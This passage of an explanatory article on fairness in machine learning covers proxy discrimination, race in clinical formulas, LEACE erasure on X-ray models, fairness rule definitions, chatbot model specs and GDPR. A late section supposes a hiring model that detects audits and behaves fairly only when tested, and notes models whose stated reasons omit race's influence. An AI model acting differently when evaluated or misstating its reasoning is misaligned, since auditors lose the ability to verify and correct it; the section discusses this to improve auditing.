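Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but other words could still act as proxies. The models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

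A model can penalize a word that has nothing to do with ability. Suppose past recruiters gave 1,000 men four stars each and 1,000 equally qualified women three, and that some harmless word appears on 30% of the women's CVs and 10% of the men's. The 400 people who used the word average 3.25 stars, and everyone else averages 3.56. A model trained to reproduce these ratings will mark the word down by about 0.3 stars. Deleting the word removes that penalty but leaves the penalties on every other word that women use more often, and a vocabulary of 50,000 terms could contain many such words.

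Dastin's account relies on five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The bias may not have been the main reason Amazon abandoned the tool, since the models often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

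### Taking race out of a clinical formula

Removing race has worked much better in the formulas doctors use to estimate kidney function. These formulas start from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out. For years, some of them gave Black patients a higher estimate, indicating healthier kidneys, than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

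The race term affected access to transplants. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If a Black patient's estimate is 18 without the race term and the term raises it by 16%, the formula gives 20.9. That patient has to wait for their kidneys to get worse, while anyone else with the same results qualifies immediately.

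A 2021 formula for estimating kidney function dropped race and kept creatinine, age and sex as inputs. These three values contain little information about a patient's race. The formula's weights are also fixed and public, so anyone can confirm that two patients with the same three values get the same estimate. The estimates may still be more accurate for some groups than for others, but the formula can't substitute other inputs for the removed attribute, which is the problem Amazon's engineers couldn't solve.

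KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools, though McGovern notes in *From Equation to Equity* (2026) that adoption has been uneven across health systems. In the Philadelphia area, a coalition of health systems has removed race from a test of lung function, a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

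The best evidence of benefit to patients comes from an effort to undo the old kidney formula's effects. OPTN, which manages the national transplant waiting list, prohibited race-based estimates from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race term, and to apply for the waiting time they had lost. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results for 181,314 candidates, in work summarised by HealthDay (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for others. It then fell by 0.10 a month, but the rate for other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit wore off.

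These figures measure the effect of restoring lost time, not of using a new formula for new patients. They also compare rates before and after the policy, so other changes affecting Black candidates at the same time could have contributed.

Most Black candidates received no extra time. Khazanchi suggested two reasons in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test results to correct. Some hospitals may have lacked the resources to search old records. At one hospital, 104 of 274 eligible patients lacked the necessary laboratory records, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Even after a term is deleted from a formula, undoing its past effects requires data that may no longer exist.

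### Cropping and masking X-rays

An X-ray has no race term to delete, and Gichoya and colleagues found that information about race is spread across the whole image. A developer can still remove parts of the image that the diagnosis doesn't need. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) tests three ways of preparing chest X-rays. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains the lungs. The third, CLAHE, evens out the contrast in small tiles across the image.

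Researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images to recognise diseases, repeating the training five times for each method. To measure how strongly the network encoded race, they trained a probe on its representation. They then tested diagnosis and race prediction on other MIMIC-CXR patients and on CheXpert.

| Preparation | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert | Average racial gap in diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
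|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the race AUC on CheXpert from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis, but made no difference to the race AUC on MIMIC-CXR. They trained their probe on MIMIC-CXR and used CheXpert only for testing. The lower score on CheXpert may mean only that the probe transferred less well between hospitals after cropping. A probe trained on CheXpert representations might have predicted race just as well after cropping as before.

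The results also don't show that cropping reduced any reliance on race. Masking gave the lowest race AUC on CheXpert but left the racial gap in diagnosis slightly larger than with no preparation. Cropping narrowed the gap on CheXpert but widened it slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035. The effects may be small partly because several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views, had already been applied to the unprepared images. Sutariya and Petersen point out that preprocessing might do more for a model trained without them.

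### Erasing an attribute from the representation

The other option is to change the representation rather than the image. Adversarial censoring does this during training. Erasure can be applied afterwards, much as Karvonen and Marks edited the internal states of hiring models. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, least-squares concept erasure.

LEACE gives every number in a representation the same average in two groups, so every weighted sum that a linear probe computes also has the same average in both. Belrose and colleagues proved that when the numbers' averages match, no linear probe can predict the group better, as measured by the usual training penalties, than one that ignores the representation and always gives the same answer. They also proved that if any of these averages differ, some linear probe can do better, so matching them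 all is necessary as well as sufficient to stop linear probes.

Many changes would achieve this, including replacing every representation with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest change that works, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new representations. For a representation $x$, the new version is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation, so $x-\mu$ is the difference between this representation and the average. Multiplying by $W$ rescales and mixes the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. $P$ then keeps only the part along the direction linked to the attribute, or along several directions if there are more than two groups. $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from $x$.

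Suppose a model represents each patient with two numbers, and the patients fall into two groups of equal size. The first number averages 3 in one group and 1 in the other, while the second averages 10 in both. Across all patients, the first number tends to rise by half a unit for each unit increase in the second. LEACE replaces the first number with the value predicted from the second. A patient with 5 and 12 gets 3 and 12, because the overall average of the first number is 2 and the second number is two units above its average, which adds 1. Both numbers then have the same average in each group, so a linear probe can't use them to tell the groups apart. Replacing everyone's first number with 2 would also hide the group from a linear probe, but it would lose more of the original information.

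The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose half of one group has a value of 1 and half has 3, while everyone in the other group has 2. The two groups have the same average, but checking whether the value is 2 identifies everyone's group. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the formula.

Even a linear classifier can remain unfair after erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Within each profession, they compared the shares of men and women it classified correctly. Erasure cut the typical difference from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the difference to 0.158. Erasure makes the classifier's average scores equal for men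 and women overall, but not within each profession, so the retrained classifier could still treat male and female nurses differently.

### What erasure did to chest X-ray models

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to test whether removing demographic information from chest X-ray models improves both fairness and privacy. They took representations of CheXpert images from existing foundation models and trained small classifiers on them to diagnose disease. They then erased age, race and sex together, trained the classifiers again, and compared the results. Probes before and after erasure gave these AUCs for two of the models:

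| Model | Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
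| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

Erasure with LEACE worked well against linear probes for race and age, but a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly. Some linear information about sex also survived in that model, possibly because the researchers fitted LEACE to single images but ran the probes on each patient's average over several images.

The erasure narrowed the largest age gaps in underdiagnosis, measured against patients aged 60 to 80. On BiomedCLIP, the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points for patients under 40 and from 8.6 to 3.5 points for patients aged 40 to 60. The improvement was smaller on RAD-DINO, where the gap for patients under 40 fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

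After erasure, patients over 80 fared worse relative to others. On BiomedCLIP, the classifiers went from mistakenly calling them healthy 2.7 points less often than patients aged 60 to 80 to doing so 3.5 points more often. The gap between Black and White patients on BiomedCLIP fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the change was too uncertain to count as an improvement, and on RAD-DINO the gap hardly changed.

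To test privacy, Askari and Golnari measured how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's X-rays had been in the training data, which is a different risk from revealing the patient's race or sex. Erasure did not hinder the attacker, whose AUC went from 0.698 to 0.700 for nonlinear classifiers on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. Patients whose demographics the models encoded more clearly were no easier to identify as training patients. Shorter training had a much larger effect. On RAD-DINO, cutting training from 30 passes through the data to five lowered the attacker's AUC from 0.907 to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

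The study covers only small classifiers attached to fixed models, so retraining a whole network might give different results. The fairness results come from only three repetitions, each with a different random split of the patients. The researchers also fitted LEACE to all the images, including those of the test patients, which a hospital could not do for patients it had yet to see. They did not repeat the erasure on their second collection, from the NIH, where the age gaps followed a different pattern. RAD-DINO's original training data also included CheXpert images.

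### Whether a fair model has to forget

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues, mainly on theoretical grounds, that developers should not aim for representations without demographic information. Some diseases are more common in some groups. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so an accurate model has to flag women at a higher rate. A representation that revealed nothing about sex, even to a nonlinear probe, would force the model to flag men and women at the same rate.

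If 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a perfect model flags 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that has to flag both groups at the same rate might flag 20% of each. For every 100 people in each group, it at best misses 10 sick people in the first and raises 10 false alarms in the second. Choosing a different rate can shift errors from one group to the other, but the two groups' error rates always add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in how common the disease is.

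A milder requirement is that the representation reveal nothing about the group among people with the same diagnosis. The model could then flag the groups at different rates. But one diagnosis can cover both mild and severe disease, and Petersen and colleagues point out that the mix may differ between groups. To make the representations match, the model would have to treat a severe case in one group like a milder case in another. It would thus treat similar patients differently because of their group, which removing the attribute was supposed to prevent.

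LEACE makes only the averages equal, so it does not impose the strict condition in this argument. But He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it can cause a similar problem. They considered a model that detects collapsed lungs, paired with an eraser that hides whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. In their X-rays, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

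Suppose a linear score is 1 for every image of a collapsed lung and 0 for every other image. It averages 0.88 across images with a tube and 0.11 across those without, and erasure has to make those averages equal. Lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 would do this, but a collapsed lung with a tube would then score only 0.23, while one without a tube would still score 1. Among patients with collapsed lungs, the score would now reveal who has a tube, and the treated ones would look almost healthy. He and colleagues proved that when an attribute and a diagnosis are linked, linear erasure must either leak the attribute in this way or destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis.

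The same mechanism could explain why erasing age helped some of Askari and Golnari's patients and not others. Younger patients in CheXpert are healthier on average, so a classifier that can estimate age may score them as healthier because they are young. Without age, it would miss fewer sick young patients, but it would also give someone aged 85 a lower disease score, which would account for the new gap among patients over 80. We can't tell from the gaps alone whether the classifiers missed fewer young patients or more patients aged 60 to 80, since either would bring the two groups closer together.

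Askari and Golnari's result is compatible with Petersen's argument. Erasure can narrow a gap that matters while slightly lowering overall accuracy, but a representation with less demographic information is not automatically fairer. A hospital that wants to use erasure needs to check the error rates for every group, including those that did well before. It needs to do this on its own patients, because Yang and colleagues found that corrections may not carry over from one hospital to another. Petersen and colleagues allow that methods that discourage models from encoding demographic information more strongly than necessary could help. To improve results for a badly served group, they would rather collect more data on it, balance the training data and look for errors in the labels.

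A developer could also equalise the averages separately among patients with and without the disease, using a version of LEACE built by He and colleagues. The disease score can then be higher in a sicker group. On the chest-tube images, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE, and it hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues did not test it on patients' age or race. It also would not account for differences in severity within a diagnosis unless the hospital had recorded severity and the eraser used it.

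## Rules for what a model may rely on

A developer who can erase an attribute still has to decide whether the model should rely on it. Most proposed rules take one of four forms. An *input rule* bars the model from receiving the attribute. A *parity rule* requires the model's output to be statistically independent of the attribute. A *dependence rule* requires the output to stay the same when the attribute changes. An *error-rate rule* requires the model to make mistakes equally often in every group.

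Anyone with a list of the inputs can check an input rule, but the other three need exact definitions. Let $A$ be a patient's group. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient is sick, and let $R$ be 1 if the model flags the patient as sick. Both are otherwise 0.

A parity rule requires that for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(R=1\mid A=a)=P(R=1\mid A=b).$$

The model has to flag the same share of each group. Researchers call this demographic parity.

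An error-rate rule compares only people with the same true condition:

$$P(R=1\mid Y=y,\,A=a)=P(R=1\mid Y=y,\,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The rule usually called equalized odds requires the model to flag sick patients at the same rate in every group, and healthy patients at the same rate in every group.

A dependence rule is about what would happen if someone changed the attribute. For a model that estimates the group internally, with $\hat A$ as the estimate, one version is

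$$P(R=1\mid do(\hat A=a))=P(R=1\mid do(\hat A=b)).$$

The word "do" means that someone sets the estimate to that value instead of selecting patients who already have it. If the two sides differ, the model uses the attribute in the sense of the earlier sections. The averages can be equal even when individual results change, because the changes can cancel out, so a stricter version requires that no patient's result change.

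### One finding, two models

Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups have a scan. A disease affects 10% of the lower-risk group and 20% of the higher-risk group. In both groups, a visible finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the finding | 80 | 160 |
| Sick, without it | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy, with the finding | 90 | 80 |
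| Healthy, without it | 810 | 720 |

A model that uses only the finding flags everyone who has it, which is 17% of the lower-risk group and 24% of the higher-risk group. In both groups it misses 20% of the sick and flags 10% of the healthy. Altogether it misses 60 sick people and raises 170 false alarms, for a total of 230 errors.

A group-inferring model also works out each patient's group from the rest of the scan (perfectly, we assume) and flags a patient only when disease is more likely than not. It flags higher-risk patients with the finding, because 67% of them are sick (160 out of 240), but not lower-risk patients with the finding, because only 47% of them are (80 out of 170). It makes 120 errors in the higher-risk group, the same as the finding-only model, and 100 in the lower-risk group, where the finding-only model makes 110. Its total is 220 errors, but it misses all 100 sick patients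 in the lower-risk group.

| Rule | Finding-only model | Group-inferring model | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Passes | Passes | The model's inputs |
| Parity | Fails (flags 17% and 24%) | Fails (flags 0% and 24%) | Each patient's group and result |
| Dependence | Passes | Fails | How the model computes its result |
| Error rate | Passes (misses 20% and 20%) | Fails (misses 100% and 20%) | Each patient's group, result and true condition |

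The input rule doesn't distinguish between the two models, because neither takes group membership as an input. Amazon's engineers ran into this weakness when they removed words from their hiring tool.

Both models fail the parity rule. As the previous section explained, equal flag rates reduce accuracy when a disease is more common in one group. Here, equalizing the rates using only the finding and the group would raise the total to about 253 errors at best. The model would also have to use information about who belongs to the higher-risk group, so meeting the parity rule would break the dependence rule.

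The dependence and error-rate rules agree in this example only because the finding is equally informative in both groups. If it appeared in 60% of the sick patients in one group, the finding-only model would still not use group membership, but it would miss twice as large a share of sick patients in that group as in the other. To equalise the error rates, a developer might have to let the model use group membership.

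The error-rate rule also depends on correct diagnoses. Suppose doctors record the disease in lower-risk patients only when they can see the finding. The records then show 80 sick patients in that group, and the finding-only model flags them all. The model appears to miss none of the sick patients in the lower-risk group but 20% of those in the higher-risk group, so it fails a test that it would pass with the true diagnoses.

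Training for accuracy favors the group-inferring model, which is right for 89.0% of patients, compared with 88.5% for the finding-only model. Developers usually train networks on a logarithmic penalty like the one described earlier for language models, and this also favors the group-inferring model. If each model gives its best possible estimate of risk, inferring the group lowers the average penalty from 0.385 to 0.376.

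The harm in this example comes partly from counting a missed disease as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss counted as more than 1.125 false alarms, the finding-only model would score better. A hospital could also lower the threshold from 50% to 40%, and the group-inferring model would then flag every patient with the finding. But real findings vary in degree, so at any threshold some patients' results would depend on their group.

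### Proxy use as association plus influence

Dependence rules come closest to what people usually mean when they say a model shouldn't rely on race. They are hard to write because a model seldom contains a single number that stands for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys earlier definitions and concludes that no one definition is clearly right. Some definitions depend on statistical association, some on causes and some on intentions.

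*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by combining association with influence. A model makes proxy use of an attribute if the result of one of its intermediate calculations is a close stand-in for the attribute and changing that result changes the model's output.

They use the example of a shop that advertises baby products to explain why both conditions matter. Suppose that buying both prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion reveals that a customer is pregnant. A shop that sends the advertisements to people who bought both is using pregnancy, even if it never recorded who was pregnant. A shop that chooses customers based on two purchases unrelated to pregnancy isn't using pregnancy, although it could have inferred who was pregnant from the same data.

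A shop could also hide that it is targeting pregnant customers. Suppose half of all customers, pregnant or not, look at advertisements. The shop sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look at them and to non-pregnant customers who don't. Half of each group receives the advertisements, so the shop passes a parity test, but only pregnant customers see them. To find the proxy, an auditor has to examine the program's internal calculation.

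The measure of association between a calculation's result $X$ and an attribute $Z$ is

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}.$$

$H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if $X$ and $Z$ are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Fairly accurate estimates can still score low. With two groups of equal size, an estimate of the group that is right 90% of the time scores 0.36, and one that is right 75% of the time scores about 0.1.

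To measure a calculation's influence, the auditor replaces its result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, keeps everything else the same, and records how often the output changes. The auditor sets a minimum for each measure and looks for calculations that exceed both.

In the scan example, the group-inferring model's estimate of the group has an association of 1 with the true group. Changing the estimate can change the model's output only for the 20.5% of patients who have the finding, and a randomly chosen replacement differs from the original half the time, so the estimate's influence is about 0.10. The finding has an influence of 0.33 on the finding-only model, but its association with the group is only 0.003. If both measures must be at least 0.05, for example, the group-inferring model makes proxy use of the group and the finding-only model doesn't.

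The measure counts prediction in both directions because, if the inputs only had to predict the attribute, nearly every model with many inputs would break the rule. For example, a long list of purchases may reveal that someone is pregnant, but knowing that someone is pregnant tells us little about what else they bought.

Datta and colleagues wrote a program that searches a model for such calculations. In one test they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict high income from census data without marital status. The tree relied on a person's recorded relationship to the household, which gave much the same information. When they removed that too and retrained the tree, it contained a new proxy that combined age, sex and financial losses. Their repair method replaces such a calculation with a constant chosen to reduce accuracy as little as possible.

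The program leaves a person to judge whether a proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted which pupils would get poor grades, time spent studying was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues thought this use acceptable because studying plainly matters for grades. They found it more worrying that a low level of education was a proxy for religion in a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia.

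To use this method, an auditor needs access to the model's internal workings, a representative set of inputs, and the attribute of each person in that set. A shop rarely records who is pregnant, so the auditor might have to infer pregnancy herself to check whether the shop is inferring it. Datta and colleagues defend this on the grounds that her purpose is different from the shop's. They also assume that the company is not trying to evade the check.

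The program handles decision trees and simple formulas, but writing out a large neural network, like those in the earlier sections, in the same form would be impractical. It can also miss many weak proxies that have a strong influence only in combination, which is how hidden attributes often enter a model. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on what a program computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. The verdict therefore also depends on how the model is written, and two models that always give the same answers may get different verdicts. For neural networks, an auditor has to use rougher methods, such as the shortcut testing described earlier.

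### Permitted and forbidden paths

An attribute can influence a decision by several routes, and some may be acceptable. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether this counts as discrimination depends partly on whether choice of department is an acceptable route from sex to rejection.

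Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned this idea into two rules. Both start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which things influence which others. Someone then has to label parts of the graph. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute is allowed to influence, such as choice of department. A *proxy* here is something the attribute influences that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a person's name.

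The stricter rule forbids every path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while the lenient rule permits every path unless it passes through a proxy. If nobody has labelled any variable on a path as resolving or as a proxy, the stricter rule forbids that path and the lenient rule allows it.

In the scan example, suppose group membership influences the risk of disease, disease produces the finding, and the finding leads to a flag. If an auditor labels the disease as a resolving variable, the finding-only model passes the strict rule. If she labels nothing, it fails, because a person's group still affects their chance of a flag. The group-inferring model has another path that bypasses the disease, from the group through the rest of the scan to the flag, so it fails the strict rule under either labelling. It fails the lenient rule only if the auditor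 labels as proxies the features that reveal the group.

Under the lenient rule, hiding a proxy from the model can make matters worse. Suppose interviewers take 3 points off the score of anyone with a foreign accent, which the auditor has labelled a proxy for national origin. A hiring model that receives only the scores will pass the penalty on. A model that also knows who has an accent can add the 3 points back. In general, if a proxy $P$ changes a score $X$ by $\beta$ points, a model of the form

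$$R=\lambda\,(X-\beta P)$$

cancels its influence. Here $P$ is 1 for a candidate with an accent and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is −3, and $\lambda$ is the weight the model gives to the corrected score. An input rule that withheld the accent would prevent the correction.

$\beta$ is hard to estimate. Candidates with an accent might score 5 points lower on average, 3 because interviewers mark down the accent and 2 because people who grew up abroad know less about local interview customs. The formula should add back only the 3 points, but the data show only the total. Adding 5 would also cancel the 2-point difference, which the lenient rule permits. Separating the two effects requires either an experiment, such as having interviewers score the same answers spoken in different accents, or assumptions about what causes what.

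Kilbertus and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind won't generally solve the problem. They compared two invented worlds in which the recorded quantities and the best possible prediction are all related in exactly the same way. In the first, the prediction comes from a variable that the auditor has labelled acceptable, while in the second it draws directly on group membership. Any check that uses only the recorded data, including a parity or error-rate check, must give the same result in both worlds, although the strict rule permits the prediction only in the first. The proof relies on influences that match exactly, and Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such matches arise naturally when people design predictors.

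Both rules therefore require a correct causal graph, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also stresses. No one can yet draw a reliable graph for race in chest X-rays, because researchers don't know which features of the image reveal it. Even a correct graph would not settle which routes are acceptable. Choice of department looks like an acceptable route if Berkeley's women chose competitive departments freely, but much less so if teachers had steered them away from the others, even if the admissions records were identical.

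### When a model should use the attribute

Banning every use of an attribute would make some diagnoses worse. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same chest pain have different risks of a heart attack, and a doctor who ignored age would order needless tests for the younger patient or take too little care with the older one. Sex similarly affects the risk of breast cancer, and the kidney formula that dropped race kept age and sex.

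If the two groups in the scan example were younger and older patients, the 47% and 67% figures would be correct, and a doctor would want to know them. The harm came when the model turned 47% into "not sick". A hospital can let a model use age to estimate risk, then set the threshold according to the harm of missing the disease. It should also check error rates by age, because an accurate risk estimate can still lead to a decision that fails one group.

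The case for permitting an attribute is strongest when it adds information about the illness that the other inputs lack, and when its relation to the illness holds where doctors will use the model. Age often meets both conditions. Race is a much weaker candidate because it stands in for many other things, such as income, whose relation to race varies from place to place. A hospital that needs to account for one of those things would usually do better to record it directly.

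Even when a model is allowed to use an attribute, it is better to supply the attribute than to let the model infer it. Hospitals nearly always know a patient's age and sex. If the model receives them as inputs, a doctor can correct a wrong birth date and see how much the correction changes the result. If the model estimates age from the scan, it may give a patient with unusually worn joints the risk estimate of someone older, and nobody will notice.

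### What developers tell their chatbots

A chatbot usually has no such record to consult, so its developer has to decide what it may do with guesses. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 29, 2026 version is based on five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions.

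OpenAI's Model Spec also has a new section on context, meaning the information a model has from earlier conversations, stored memories and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, the model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. It should not use information merely because it is available. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. These principles are general enough to cover guesses about a user's age, gender or background as well as their taste in food.

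This is a dependence rule with exceptions. The model may use a guess if the benefit outweighs the risk that the guess is wrong or out of date, or that the answer will reach the wrong audience. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once told the model she is pregnant asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The pregnancy example is an easy one. The case would be harder if the user had never mentioned a pregnancy but her questions over several weeks suggested one, and she now asked for a sushi recipe. A warning about raw fish could protect her, but it could also reveal what the model had guessed to someone reading over her shoulder. Telling everyone who asks for the recipe that pregnant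 women should avoid raw fish would solve this problem.

The Spec also requires the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. Current models may not be able to do this. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the reasons models gave left out the influence of race. A model could break a rule about what it may rely on and then deny it in an answer that sounds honest. In a passage that KIberblick quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully follow the Spec.

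Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the January version of its guidance for Claude models, sets out a few things Claude should never do, but mostly describes considerations for it to weigh. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself. Judgement suits questions about a user's age, since a clue that matters in a conversation about drugs may not matter in one about algebra. It also makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Claude only sometimes checks a user's age before answering, and that users could get round the checks by starting a new chat.

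### Guessing a user's age on purpose

OpenAI has gone further with age and built a system to infer it. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on January 20 that ChatGPT would start estimating which accounts belong to people under 18. The system considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation to these factors. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and extreme dieting advice.

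When OpenAI uses a system to estimate users' ages, age is no longer a hidden attribute. The output is meant to depend on age, so a rule against depending on it would ban the system outright. The law and ordinary morality both treat children differently from adults, and asking for a birth date doesn't work well when a child has a reason to lie. These are good reasons to infer age, but the harm from mistakes still matters.

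In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors. The system identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly classifies 5% of the adults as minors. It will therefore restrict 45 minors and about 48 adults, so just over half of the people it restricts will be adults. OpenAI accepts such mistakes by defaulting to the safer version when it is unsure. A wrongly restricted adult loses some features until they prove their age, while a child mistaken for an adult gets none of the protections.

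The system could also make more errors for some groups than for others. An adult who studies, chats about video games or keeps unusual hours may look younger to the system than one with an office job. Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions gives an error rate, overall or for any group, so outsiders can't apply an error-rate rule.

Users can see and challenge ChatGPT's estimate of whether they are adults, which is more than job applicants can usually do when a model assesses them. The account settings show whether ChatGPT treats the user as an adult. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave, but an adult who is restricted as a result can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI then stops estimating that person's age. People who object to the estimate on privacy grounds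 therefore have to share a selfie or an identity document to stop it.

### When a model recognises a test

Most of these rules need testing, and whether a conversation is a test can be a hidden attribute too, though one of the situation rather than the user. Nobody tells the model whether it is being tested, but it may be able to infer this from an unusually neat scenario, an invented company or a question that only a researcher would ask.

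In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the October Model Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task "shows signs of being" a simulation or an evaluation. Like a dependence rule, this requirement lets the model suspect a test but not act differently because of the suspicion. Mowshowitz asks why the requirement covers only side effects, since direct effects matter as well.

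Tests alone can't show that a model follows these rules. Suppose a hiring model favours one group in 10% of matched pairs of real CVs, but treats the groups equally whenever it detects a test. If it detects 90% of test pairs, an auditor who submits 1,000 pairs will find about 10 biased decisions instead of 100, and may attribute them to chance. A model that detected every test and followed the rules only then would pass an audit of any rule in this section if the auditor checked only its answers.

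More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. An auditor can also compare test results with records of real decisions, or look for the internal signal that marks an input as a likely test, suppress it and run the test again. But suppression, like any other erasure, can be incomplete.

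## Inferred attributes in European and American law

Developers can choose which of the rules in the previous section to adopt, but the law already limits what they may do with attributes such as race. Legislators wrote most of these laws for human decisions or recorded data, so it is often unclear how they apply to an attribute that a model learned without its designers intending it. In Europe, privacy law may apply as soon as a person's data can reveal the attribute. American discrimination law applies to decisions, and the main dispute is whether unequal results alone make a decision unlawful.

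### Data that become sensitive by inference

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing *special categories* of personal data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data. The special categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data, which can include recordings of how someone moves, also count when a company processes them to identify a person. Age, sex and income are not special categories.

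The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has ruled several times that data can fall into a special category by inference. One case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), concerned a Lithuanian law on conflicts of interest. People who received public funds had to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the declarations were published online (Inside Privacy, *Special category data by inference*). A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it (Van Bael & Bellis, *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*). The court therefore extended the special categories to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" (quoted in Matheson, *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*).

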